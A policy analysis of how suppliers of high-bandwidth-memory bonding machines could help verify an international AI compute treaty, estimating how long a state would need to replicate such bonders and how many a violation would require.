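# How long a chip-equipment chokepoint lasts: replication time in the design of AI treaty verification

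## What equipment suppliers can contribute to verifying an AI treaty

An AI treaty is an agreement between states to limit the computing power anyone may use to develop advanced AI systems. None exists yet, though several groups have drafted one. Verification means checking that the parties keep to the limits. Under the drafts, most of this checking would rely on hardware, because large-scale training takes thousands of specialised processors, called AI accelerators or AI chips, which only a handful of companies can make. Those companies buy their production machines from a small number of toolmakers. An input is a chokepoint if AI chips can't be made without it and so few suppliers make it that controlling or monitoring them covers nearly all production.

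A treaty could use a chokepoint by requiring toolmakers to refuse some sales, report the rest, and service the machines they sell. This supplier layer would be one of several largely independent ways to check compliance. It weakens once a state can make and use the machines without foreign suppliers, because inspectors can then learn little about that state's production from its purchases. The time a state needs to reach that point, counted from a stated starting date, is the replication time, and it determines how long a treaty can rely on the toolmakers.

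### What a treaty has to verify

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest drafts of an AI treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could hold more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place outside monitored sites. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 accelerator, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

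Inspectors must then establish that the declared chips do only permitted work and that there are no undeclared chips. To check declared chips, the drafts propose resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, and rerunning a sample of the declared workloads. Equipment suppliers can't help with these checks, because a machine used to make a chip holds no information about what the chip later computes.

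Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, separate undeclared chips that already exist from new ones that might escape tracking. Finding existing chips relies on declarations, sales records, whistleblowers and satellites, though satellites become unreliable for smaller data centers. New chips are easier because inspectors can follow them from the factory. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when a state joins. Equipment suppliers can help track the new chips.

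What equipment suppliers can contribute to verification has had little attention. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include tracking of chip production and two include export controls on chip-plant equipment. Their comparison has no category for tracking the equipment itself, although they say it would strengthen controls on chip plants as the permitted amount of computing falls. They also say that a covert plant cannot make frontier AI chips today, because the work is too complex and the building too large. They expect this to hold for some years, which is a reason not to hurry.

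If they are right, counting chipmaking machines adds little against a wholly secret chip plant in the near term. It should add more against a declared plant that produces more than it reports. It might also help against a site that only assembles parts diverted from elsewhere, for example by stacking memory. Such a site could presumably be much smaller than a full chip plant.

### High-bandwidth memory and its bonders

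AI accelerators often sit idle waiting for data because processors have sped up much more than the channels connecting them to memory. Ordinary memory chips use relatively narrow channels on a circuit board. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead stacks several memory dies, or pieces of patterned silicon, on a base die that routes signals in and out. Tiny vertical connections called through-silicon vias link the layers. The stack sits beside the processor on a shared sheet of silicon, the interposer, which has room for many more parallel channels. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) puts HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip and notes that every major maker of AI chips, including Huawei, uses it.

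A bonder is the machine that places and joins the dies. A thermocompression bonder applies heat and pressure to small solder bumps between one die and the next. Samsung and Micron use this method, bonding the dies one at a time with an insulating film between the layers. SK Hynix, the largest HBM producer, heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound. Zakaria (2025), in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, credits that method with higher throughput and better heat dissipation. SK Hynix must still place each die accurately before heating the stack, and a later version of its process adds a temporary bonding step to stop thin dies from warping. The work a bonder does per stack therefore depends on the process, which matters to anyone inferring output from the number of machines.

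Hybrid bonders join copper surfaces directly, without solder, which makes the stack shorter. An industry standard limits stack height, but JEDEC, which sets the standard, is reportedly considering raising the limit from about 775 to about 900 micrometres. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that this could delay volume use of hybrid bonding by five years. Hanmi Semiconductor, a South Korean toolmaker, is aiming for volume use of its own hybrid bonder in 2029–2030. Thermocompression bonders are therefore probably the ones to monitor for the rest of this decade.

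Another kind of machine, the 2.5D bonder, is sometimes confused with the machines that stack memory. It is also necessary for an AI chip, but it attaches finished HBM stacks and processors to the interposer.

### Denial, counting and observation

The simplest thing suppliers can do is refuse to sell to a buyer in breach of the treaty, or to any site outside the monitoring system. Scher and colleagues provide for export controls on the inputs to chip manufacturing, and Koopmanschap and Barten propose that states deny by default any transfer of chipmaking equipment outside the regime. The threat of refusal gives a buyer who needs more or newer machines a reason to comply, but a buyer who already has enough can ignore it for as long as those machines run.

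Counting puts a ceiling on output. A toolmaker knows how many bonders it has delivered, to whom and where. Suppose a state has N bonders, each placing r dies an hour for h hours a year. With L dies in a stack, m stacks on an accelerator, and a fraction y of packaged accelerators that work, the state can make at most

N × r × h × y / (L × m)

accelerators a year. To get a feel for the size of this, take one bonder that places 100 dies an hour for 6,000 hours. Both numbers are assumptions for the sake of the arithmetic, and real speeds depend on the model and the process. The machine makes 600,000 placements, enough for 37,500 stacks of sixteen dies. Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator carries eight stacks, and AI Frontiers assumes that seven in ten packaged chips work, which gives roughly 3,300 accelerators a year from one machine. If each is worth about one H100-equivalent, that is some two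 hundred times what Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep unmonitored.

Inspectors can learn a lot from a count of bonders because each machine accounts for so many chips. For the same reason, the count has to be nearly perfect, and even one bonder that a buyer resells or moves without notice is a serious gap. Counting new sales also misses machines delivered before the treaty, so inspectors would need a starting inventory.

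Suppliers can observe chipmaking equipment after they sell it, because complicated machines need regular servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis from mid-2026, describes how the Dutch lithography company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' plants to calibrate machines, swap parts and do preventive maintenance. These staff see which machines are present and whether they are running. Orders for spare parts provide similar information remotely. If a company declares ten bonders but orders parts at the rate expected for twenty, it may have undeclared machines. Some experts whom ChinaTalk cites think China's most advanced lithography and etching tools would be inoperable within a year without their makers' help.

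ChinaTalk itself doubts it. The field engineers in China are mostly local hires or subcontractors, who would stay behind if the foreign company left and could keep fixing the machines for higher pay. Unauthorised parts vendors are common across the industry. Both points also make service staff a weaker source of information, because an engineer who lives under the inspected government may not feel free to report on it, and a plant can buy spares from vendors who report to nobody. All of this evidence concerns lithography, deposition and etching machines. Whether bonders need as much support from their makers is an open question, and the value of suppliers' observations for HBM depends heavily on the answer.

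Export controls and the supplier layer have only the denial of supply in common. The seller's government imposes export controls without the buyer's consent, and the buyer's natural response is to stock up. AI Frontiers reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies acquired about 7 million Samsung HBM stacks in the month between the announcement of US controls and their start, on top of 6 million in the months before. Together, these are enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips. By one analysis, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading memory maker, has bought enough equipment to last through 2026 or 2027.

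Denying service can also prevent toolmakers from observing how their machines are used. US rules already prohibit the American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials from servicing machines in China's advanced plants, so their engineers no longer see what happens inside. A treaty that relied on toolmakers' observations would have to license service at every declared site and deny it only to buyers that breached the treaty. Unlike export controls, this would require the consent of the inspected state.

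### How few suppliers there are

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron account for 97% of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers. The article does not say who measured this share or how it divides among the three companies. Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as the only producers, which is slightly too strong because CXMT already makes an older generation of HBM.

The research firm TechInsights puts Hanmi's share of the market for thermocompression bonders used in HBM at 71.2%, according to a March 2026 report in the Korean business newspaper 아시아경제, *한미반도체, 세미콘 차이나서 '2.5D TC 본더' 첫 공개* (2026), which does not state the year measured. Memory and foundry companies around the world rely on Hanmi's machines, and the company has warned that demand could exceed supply from 2027, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag*.

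Hanmi's 71.2% share of thermocompression bonder sales is large but falls short of "nearly all production". Competitors sell the rest, and a buyer with something to hide would go to them first, so a supplier layer for these machines would have to include them too. Hanmi's share of installed machines may also differ from its share of sales.

Hybrid bonding looks more open to competition. The Dutch firms ASML and Besi are among the companies pursuing it, and Hsiao (2026) reports in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* that China's largest toolmakers are already investing in it.

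### Whether the chokepoint exists today

A treaty can make use of concentrated supply, but concentration alone does not control anything. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced controls on HBM and on 24 types of chipmaking equipment. The main rule is *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* lists HBM under a new classification, 3A090.c. US controls also cover the etching tools used to make through-silicon vias.

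Zakaria, writing in late 2025, states that export controls do not restrict the sale of bonding equipment for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In February 2026, AI Frontiers listed hybrid bonding among the gaps in the controls and urged the US to consider restricting it.

Hanmi markets its bonders openly in Shanghai, so it presumably expects no trouble from the South Korean government either. At the Semicon China trade fair there in March 2026, it said that foundries in China and Taiwan had asked for its new bonders and that delivery was near. These were 2.5D bonders, so the statement doesn't prove a sale of memory-stacking equipment to China. Hanmi did show a memory-stacking machine at the fair, the Wide TC Bonder, which it then planned to launch in the second half of 2026. *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch* (Chiang, 2026) reports that the launch has since slipped to 2027.

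The law does not seem to have changed since. ChinaTalk reported in mid-2026 that Washington had not substantively updated its chip-equipment controls after December 2024. The change most likely to matter is the MATCH Act, a bill that would press US allies to adopt controls as strict as America's. Members introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) reports that the bill was still not law in early December 2026, and that Congress had a few weeks to decide whether to attach it to the annual defence bill.

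The committee text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (Baumgartner, 2026), does not mention bonders but could still cover them. Agencies would review each year which equipment counts as a chokepoint, and could add bonders to the list. The text also seeks to bar "all applicable items" from advanced chip plants in China and a few other countries. It defines these items so broadly that a foreign machine qualifies if it contains a chip presumed to be made with US technology, and a modern bonder almost certainly contains one. ChinaTalk reads the bill as covering CXMT by name. A separate company that only stacked dies made elsewhere might not be covered, depending on how regulators interpret "production of advanced-node integrated circuits".

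Even if Congress passed this text, it would only deny China equipment. Servicing, which the bill defines to include remote diagnosis, software updates and training, would need a license, so the toolmakers would probably see less of Chinese plants than they do now. The act would also lapse after five years.

Bonders therefore appear to have been on open sale at the end of 2026, so a treaty could not take over an existing supplier layer for HBM. Its parties would have to create one. They would need the agreement of South Korea, because the Korean firm Hanmi supplies most of the machines, and of the states where Hanmi's competitors are based. They would also have to trace the bonders already sold. Hanmi is expanding its output to meet the shortage it expects from 2027, so the later the tracing starts, the more machines it would have to cover.

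## What counts as replication, and when the clock starts and stops

A forecast that China will copy the HBM bonder in five years could be right or wrong depending on what counts as a copy and when the five years begin. A toolmaker may show a working machine years before anyone makes chips with it. And a machine that no commercial memory maker would choose may still be good enough for a country that wants to break a treaty.

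### From prototype to parity

A toolmaker has a working prototype once its machine can bond dies in a laboratory. In qualification, a customer tests the machine on a production line before deciding whether to buy in volume. The machine reaches volume production when the customer steadily produces stacks with it. Independence in subcomponents means the toolmaker can get the machine's parts, such as heated bond heads, positioning stages and cameras, without foreign suppliers. Parity means the machine is as fast, accurate and reliable as the best foreign one. The order can vary, since a toolmaker might sell in volume for years while importing parts, and might never reach parity.

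Samsung's dealings with ASMPT, a toolmaker based in Singapore, show that a tool can work long before a chipmaker adopts it. Samsung gets most of its thermocompression bonders from its subsidiary SEMES and has been looking for more suppliers since 2025. ZDNet Korea reported in April 2026 that Samsung had been running initial tests of ASMPT's bonder until the end of the first quarter, but only as laboratory demonstrations. The two companies then agreed on a joint evaluation project, in which ASMPT installs a finished machine on Samsung's mass-production line to test its performance and reliability. Samsung may still not buy the machine, because it could perform poorly on the line or the companies could fail to agree on a price.

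ASMPT had already supplied bonders to SK Hynix by 2024, when it also sent Micron a demonstration machine, according to the market-research firm TrendForce. SK Hynix ordered seven more in November 2025 (TrendForce, 2025). Although SK Hynix, the largest HBM producer, was already buying its bonders, ASMPT still had to start with a laboratory demonstration at Samsung, perhaps partly because Samsung and SK Hynix join their stacks differently.

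With hybrid bonders, the gap comes later, between qualification and commercial use. SEMES has apparently passed Samsung's qualification with one, while its competitor Hanwha Semitech finished developing a machine in February 2026 and sent SK Hynix an evaluation system in April, according to TrendForce. But as of April 2026, no company had used hybrid bonding in commercial HBM.

Samsung's caution is a poor guide to how fast a determined state would move, because Samsung has other suppliers and can wait. A government could order a memory maker to adopt the domestic machine and fix its faults on the production line, but that would still take time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that a chipmaking tool needs years of testing and feedback from buyers to reach the yield and throughput manufacturers demand. It adds that Chinese toolmakers have struggled to find buyers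 willing to help. China's shortage of HBM has probably made buyers more willing.

News reports about Chinese bonders often don't distinguish between the stages of replication. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* named Naura, Maxwell and U-Precision as developers of tools for assembling HBM. Naura's machines do etching, deposition and cleaning, none of which joins dies. Maxwell reportedly has a hybrid bonder, but HBM makers still use thermocompression bonding. It was unclear what U-Precision offers, and there was no indication of how ready any of these tools were for mass production.

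The Loong series of thermocompression bonders from the Chinese company PrecisioNext may be closer to a copy of Hanmi's machines. Promotional text in Photonics Online (2025) describes the newest model as suitable for HBM and ready to support customers from prototyping to mass production. This is good evidence that the machine exists, but not that a memory maker has qualified it.

Making the memory is also easy to confuse with making bonders, the machines that stack it. CXMT began making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, around September 2026. It may have used only imported bonders, in which case China has made progress on HBM without replicating the tool.

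### When to start counting

Suppose a government first funds a bonder program in 2024, foreign toolmakers stop selling to it in 2028, a treaty enters into force in 2029, and the state can do without foreign bonders in 2031. Replication took seven years from the start of the program, three from the cut-off and two from the treaty. Analysts who agree on these facts could still report very different replication times, depending on which start date they use.

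Counting from the first national program includes all the work, so it is the natural choice for comparisons with earlier cases of copying, but the start date is often hard to determine. CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, according to *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard in October 2026. The Chinese chipmaker XMC has had an HBM line under construction since February 2024. Both are memory projects, and neither date shows when anyone in China started designing a bonder. A program can also exist for years with little money and no customers, so a long duration may only reflect a lack of urgency.

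The cut-off of supply is easier to date, and it makes copying urgent, but it hasn't happened for bonders. In April 2025, a few months after the US controls on HBM itself, TrendForce (2025) reported that Chinese memory firms were among those showing interest in Hanmi's bonders. The HBM ban gave these firms a reason to make HBM, and therefore to buy bonders. They have less reason to copy bonders while they can still buy them.

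But open sale also helps a future copier, because its engineers can take the machines apart. CSET lists inspection and reverse engineering among the ways Chinese toolmakers could catch up. If supply stopped in 2028, Chinese engineers would already have had years of access to the machines. The replication time of a state that had never owned the tool it copied would then probably overestimate how long China would need.

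The people drafting a treaty need to know how long replication will take after the treaty enters into force, because that's how long they can rely on the supplier layer. But the state may have made much of its progress by then. Negotiations could take years, and a government that expects limits on its bonder purchases has good reason to start copying during the talks. Drafters can account for this by estimating replication time from an earlier event, such as the cut-off, and then adjusting for the years that have passed and what the state achieved in them.

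### When to stop counting

In commercial terms, CXMT is far from catching up. The Tribune's *Chinas CXMT starts small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers*, a September 2026 news-agency report, cites people familiar with the company who put it three to five years behind the leading producers. The Standard's sources say only 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E is usable, against about 70% at SK Hynix. They also say it performed more like the previous generation in tests and will probably cost more than foreign equivalents. CXMT plans to start limited production anyway, because Chinese AI chipmakers can't get enough memory elsewhere. If companies accept such yields to relieve a shortage, a government secretly breaking a treaty would presumably accept even lower ones.

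The standard for parity also keeps rising. *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*, a 2026 ASMPT white paper by Eitan, describes tightening die placement accuracy from 2 micrometres to 0.8 for stacks of sixteen. A state could try for a decade to match that accuracy and fail, while its older, less accurate machines could be building eight-die stacks for accelerators that work well enough.

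For a treaty, then, replication is complete when the state can make enough stacks for a violation without a foreign supplier noticing. How many stacks are enough depends on the treaty. Under the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in Scher and colleagues' draft, a few dozen unmonitored accelerators would be a violation. A hundred thousand could reach the draft's training limit of 10^24 operations in about seven hours, if each performed 10^15 operations a second and training used 40% of that capacity.

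A foreign supplier might notice a state's orders for parts as well as for finished machines. Suppose the state's own bonders need a heated head that only two foreign companies make. Both would see the orders, and a treaty could require the companies to report them. Ordinary motors and cameras have thousands of buyers, so orders for them would reveal almost nothing. To avoid notice, the state therefore only needs to replace the foreign parts whose orders would reveal what it is building. CSET recommends that governments find out which components of chipmaking tools are chokepoints, but whether a bonder contains any is an open question.

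The clock should stop before the tool reaches volume production, because a state running a secret program doesn't need commercial success or even very many machines. It may not want to rely on bonders that have never run in a real factory, but it could test them openly. Unless the treaty forbids it, a declared memory plant may use domestic machines, and its engineers can spend years improving them before the government installs a few more at a secret site. Inspectors at the declared plant could watch this happen, which would give them at least some warning.

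### How many bonders a violation takes

Take 100,000 accelerators, each with eight stacks of eight memory dies. Every memory die needs one bond, either to the base die or to the die below it, so the total is

100,000 × 8 × 8 = 6.4 million bonds.

If a bond takes 10 seconds and the machine runs 70% of the time, or about 6,130 hours a year, one bonding head makes about 2.2 million bonds a year, and three heads are enough. If half the stacks fail, the state needs six. The ASMPT machines that SK Hynix ordered in 2025 have two heads each, so three machines could be enough even then.

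Published figures can replace some of these assumptions. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimates that an advanced thermocompression bonder handles 500 to 1,000 dies an hour and costs about $1.25 million. The estimate is a few years old and covers such bonders in general, so HBM production may well be slower. The Standard's yield figures are 70% for SK Hynix and 20% for the bottom of CXMT's range. The table shows how many machines would be needed to make the 6.4 million good bonds in a year. It includes a slow case of 100 dies an hour, the rate used earlier to estimate one bonder's output.

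| Dies placed per hour by one machine | All stacks work | 70% work | 50% work | 20% work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (slow case) | 11 | 15 | 21 | 53 |
| 360 (one head, 10 seconds a bond) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| 500 (SemiAnalysis, low end) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| 1,000 (SemiAnalysis, high end) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Which row applies depends on whether the bonder finishes each joint itself or only tacks the dies in place for a later step. Garrou (2018), in *Insights From Leading Edge*, lists several versions of both. Eitan notes that the film method, which Samsung and Micron use, has lower throughput. Chen and Li, in *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap*, report that CXMT chose SK Hynix's method of heating the whole stack for its earlier HBM3. If a violator used that method too, the faster rows would probably be more accurate.

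The 20% column is probably too pessimistic about bonders. CXMT's published yield covers the whole production line and doesn't separate dies that fail before stacking from stacks that fail afterwards. A die rejected before stacking takes up no time on the bonder.

Bonding errors accumulate quickly, though. If each bond succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a stack of eight works with probability p^8. If a machine gets 96% of its bonds right, 72% of its stacks work. If it gets 82% right, only 20% do. A memory maker competing with SK Hynix would reject the second machine, but a state could break the treaty with eleven of them running at 500 dies an hour. They would cost about $14 million at SemiAnalysis's price.

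These are small numbers by the industry's standards. TrendForce reported an estimate that one SK Hynix order to Hanmi in June 2026 covered about 15 bonders. In 2024, Hanmi planned to raise its capacity from 264 machines a year to 420 in 2025, according to TrendForce. The copying state needs only workshop-scale production. Once its engineers can build one bonder that makes passable stacks, building ten more shouldn't take long, so the clock stops soon after the first adequate machine.

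The example counts only bonds. It leaves out where the state gets its memory dies, base dies and processors, and who packages them. It also assumes that the machines run at full speed from the first day, though home-made ones may break down more often. Newer accelerators use taller stacks, and some accelerators fail after packaging, which wastes the good memory in them. Suppose the stacks have twelve dies, seven in ten packaged accelerators work, one stack in five is good, and the machines run only 35% of the time. At 500 dies an hour, the state would need 45 bonders, compared with the roughly 50 that Micron reportedly ordered from Hanmi at once in 2025.

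The example also leaves out imported machines. A state that kept a dozen of Hanmi's bonders out of the treaty's starting inventory could make the same stacks without copying anything. The supplier layer would then fail for a reason that replication time doesn't measure.

### Replication time as a probability

Nobody knows when a state will reach this point, so it makes sense to treat the replication time as a random variable T. Its survival function,

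S(t) = P(T > t),

is the probability that the state has not replicated the tool t years after the starting date. S(t) begins at 1 if the state has clearly not done so at the start, and it can only fall. It may level off above zero, because the state might never succeed or never try. The median replication time is the t at which S(t) = 0.5. Adding up the area under the curve from 0 to D gives the expected number of years without replication in the first D years.

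The working assumption is that replication takes three to seven years from the cut-off of supply. No published estimate supports this range, and the range alone doesn't determine a curve. In one simple version, the state's chance of having succeeded is 10% after three years and rises by 20 percentage points in each of the next four, so that S(3) = 0.9, S(4) = 0.7, S(5) = 0.5, S(6) = 0.3 and S(7) = 0.1.

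If the treaty enters into force a years after the cut-off and the state has not yet succeeded, the probability that the layer lasts another t years is S(a + t) / S(a). On the same curve, the layer has a 90% chance of lasting three years if the treaty starts on the day of the cut-off, but a chance of S(7) / S(4) = 0.1 / 0.7, or about 14%, if it starts four years later. A replication time is therefore of little use to treaty drafters without a starting date.

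The adjustment assumes that inspectors know the state has not succeeded, and this may be the hardest thing to establish, because the finishing line is production that foreign suppliers don't notice. What inspectors really know is that they have seen no sign of it. Say that they would have spotted replication by year five with probability d, and that they never raise false alarms. After five quiet years, the probability that the tool is still uncopied is

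S(5) / (S(5) + (1 − S(5)) × (1 − d)).

With S(5) = 0.5, this is 71% if d = 0.6 but only 53% if d = 0.1, barely above the 50% estimate before inspection. A long period without detections is reassuring only if the inspectors had a good chance of detecting something.

Milestones allow a similar update. Let E be some event, such as a memory maker qualifying a domestic bonder within two years of the cut-off. By Bayes' rule,

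S(t | E) = P(E | T > t) × S(t) / P(E).

Suppose analysts give the state a 60% chance of reaching this milestone if it will replicate the tool within five years, and a 20% chance if it will take longer. S(5) then falls from 0.5 to 0.25 if the state reaches the milestone, and rises to 0.67 if it misses. Repeating the calculation for other values of t gives the rest of the curve. Analysts should write down the two probabilities beforehand, since it's tempting to decide afterwards that a missed milestone never mattered.

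China's recent progress on HBM has been mixed. Chen and Li reported in November 2025 that CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026. Mujtaba, in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM Roadblock*, later reported a delay to the second half of 2026, and in November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* found that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. However, CXMT had started risk production, an early run before the process is fully qualified, of the more advanced HBM3E.

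This should probably not change an estimate for bonders much, since CXMT could reach or miss these dates for reasons unrelated to who makes its bonders. If risk production had a 50% chance of happening where replication takes less than five years, and a 40% chance where it takes longer, seeing it happen would lower S(5) only from 0.5 to 0.44. Analysts also have to avoid counting the same news twice, because the Tribune's report goes back to an article in The Information, which The Standard also credits with first reporting CXMT's HBM3E plans.

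News about the bonders themselves would be stronger evidence, for example that a named memory maker runs a domestic bonder on its production line, or that it has stopped ordering foreign ones while its output grows. For now, the absence of such news is weak evidence that domestic bonders aren't ready, since a Chinese company that can buy from Hanmi may pass over a working domestic machine because Hanmi's is better. After a cut-off it would no longer have that choice, so a missed milestone would be much stronger evidence.

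## How long copying has taken in comparable cases

No published estimate supports the three-to-seven-year range for bonders, so the best test is how long other machines have taken to copy. China's attempts to replace foreign chipmaking tools are the closest comparison. Uranium centrifuges and jet engines show how widely the times can vary, and two Korean companies show how slowly a new kind of bonder can reach production even without restrictions on its maker.

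### China's lithography and etching tools

Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells them. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a paper by Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, dates China's loss of access to EUV machines to July 2019, when the US persuaded the Dutch government to cancel the licence for EUV exports to SMIC, China's most advanced contract chipmaker.

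In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV lithography machine. According to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), former ASML engineers built it under false names, using parts from older ASML machines. StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors* adds that they finished it in early 2025 in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, as part of a six-year government effort, which implies that the program began around 2019. The prototype generates EUV light but had made no working chips, which the government wants it to do by 2028. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* reports that Huawei has tried to recruit ASML engineers since at least 2020. The prototype took five to six years, whether counted from the start of the program or from the cut-off.

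Production still looks distant. In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) described a prototype that had not produced chips. *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports that Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed in October that China is developing EUV machines but gave no date. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University, considers a one-off demonstration possible but a Chinese machine for high-volume manufacturing unlikely within the next decade. In The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, he notes that Nikon and Canon, which long dominated lithography, never managed to build an EUV machine for high-volume manufacturing.

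Immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography is older and easier than extreme-ultraviolet lithography. It puts a layer of water between the lens and the silicon to print finer patterns, and chipmakers can print even finer ones by exposing the same layer of the chip repeatedly. Chinese companies can still buy many of ASML's DUV machines. Reuters reported in July 2026 that the state-owned company Aishengna had begun producing a domestic immersion DUV machine (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, The Straits Times). One of the teams Aishengna absorbed started testing a prototype in 2025. The company reportedly planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for customers including SMIC and CXMT, but the machine still needs more testing.

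How long the effort took depends heavily on the starting date. Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and reached production three years later. But the Chinese government set a target for domestic immersion machines in 2015 and made self-sufficiency in chip technology an official goal in 2006. Counted from those dates, the effort took 11 or 20 years.

Chinese companies have done best in etching, which removes material from the silicon. Domestic suppliers account for 50–60% of etching tools for older chip processes but under 5% of lithography tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking* (May 2026). The market leader, AMEC, supplies Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a large maker of flash memory. An AMEC etcher for 5-nanometre processes has also reportedly passed the checks of TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, according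 to CNews' *Китай резко ускорил импортозамещение «железа» для выпуска чипов* (2026). Etching shows that China can replace foreign chipmaking tools in production, but it is hard to derive a replication time from it because there is no single date when the Chinese tools became good enough.

### Centrifuges and jet engines

Gas centrifuges spin uranium gas to separate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. R. Scott Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, uses the history of about twenty national programs to argue that a state can develop a basic centrifuge without an advanced industry. He concludes that supply controls can't prevent this for long. Pakistan began its program in the mid-1970s, first enriched uranium in 1978 and could make weapons-grade material by the early to mid-1980s. But it had stolen European designs and bought many parts abroad, so it still depended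 on foreign suppliers when it reached production.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli are much more sceptical about copying modern weapons. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argue that these weapons have become so complex that plans and samples are no longer enough to copy them, because much of the knowledge lies in the experience of the organisations that build them. China's WS-10 fighter engine fits this argument. Work on it began in the late 1980s, but it entered service in Chinese fighters only around 2010, and China kept buying Russian engines after that.

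A bonder is probably closer to the centrifuge than to an EUV machine in how hard it is to copy. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components and costs $200–300 million, according to The Korea Herald. That is at least 160 times SemiAnalysis's price for an advanced thermocompression bonder. Price is only a crude measure of how hard a machine is to copy, but a gap that large is some evidence that the bonder is easier. A bonder still has to place dies to within a micrometre or two, thousands of times a day, and achieving that might be much harder than making the machine work once.

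### Bonder makers that were never cut off

Hanwha Semitech supplied its first hybrid bonder to customers in January 2022. Four years later it announced a second generation, which it planned to deliver for performance tests in the first half of 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Hanwha Semitech unveils 2nd-generation hybrid bonder*. ZDNet Korea reports that Hanmi launched a hybrid bonder for HBM in 2020. Hanmi's target for volume use is 2029–2030, nine or ten years later. Both companies could buy parts anywhere and were near the world's largest HBM producers.

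These delays are weak evidence of how hard the machines are to copy, because memory makers could keep using thermocompression bonders. A state cut off from both kinds of bonder would not wait for the better kind.

Hanwha moved much faster with its thermocompression bonder, which had a ready market. The company officially delivered one to a customer in March 2025 and sold more than 90 billion won's worth (about $68 million) that year. At SemiAnalysis's price, this would be roughly fifty machines, more than the 45 in the pessimistic version of the earlier violation example. A competent toolmaker can apparently supply enough bonders for a large violation within a year of its first delivery, although Hanwha had already spent years developing its machine.

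### Where Chinese bonders stand

For thermocompression, the latest confirmed stage is customer trials. Quick Intelligent, a Chinese maker of soldering and packaging equipment, told investors in November 2026 that several customers were helping it adjust and validate its machine, and that it expected revenue from the machine starting in 2027. 第一财经's *快克智能：TCB设备预计2027年逐步实现收入贡献* (2026) doesn't name the customers. They may not be memory makers, since packaging companies also use thermocompression bonders.

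Chinese toolmakers claim to be further along with hybrid bonders. Naura launched one in March 2026 and says in its half-yearly report that the machine has passed a client's verification and won volume orders, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Naura to Buy Semiconductor Packaging Equipment Startup for USD61 Million*. 박 (2026), in *中 반도체 장비사, 전공정 넘어 후공정까지 국산화 속도*, takes the same report to mean that customers have begun using the machine. Neither account names a customer or places the machine on an HBM line. In October 2026 Naura agreed to buy a start-up, Nuohe Jianwei, whose hybrid bonder was still in validation. The purchase suggests that Naura doesn't regard the problem as solved, though it may just want more engineers.

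The chairman of Piotech, a deposition specialist, said in September 2026 that the company's products related to hybrid bonding were already in large-scale production, as 中金在线's *拓荆科技吕光泉：Hybrid Bonding相关产品已在大规模量产 推进三维IC装备中心建设* (2026) reports. Products "related to" hybrid bonding could include machines that clean or inspect surfaces as well as those that bond them.

The table puts these cases side by side. The dates for centrifuges and jet engines are approximate.

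| Case | Start | Working machine | Production use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography, China | About 2019, the year of the cut-off | Early 2025 | None by August 2026; official goal of working chips by 2028 | Allen; StratNews Global; James |
| Immersion DUV lithography, China | 2006 (national plan) or 2015 (dated target) | Prototype tests in 2025 | About five machines planned for 2026, with more testing needed | Allen; The Straits Times |
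| Etching tools, China | 2006 (national plan) | No clear date | 50–60% domestic for older processes by 2026 | Allen; Tom's Hardware |
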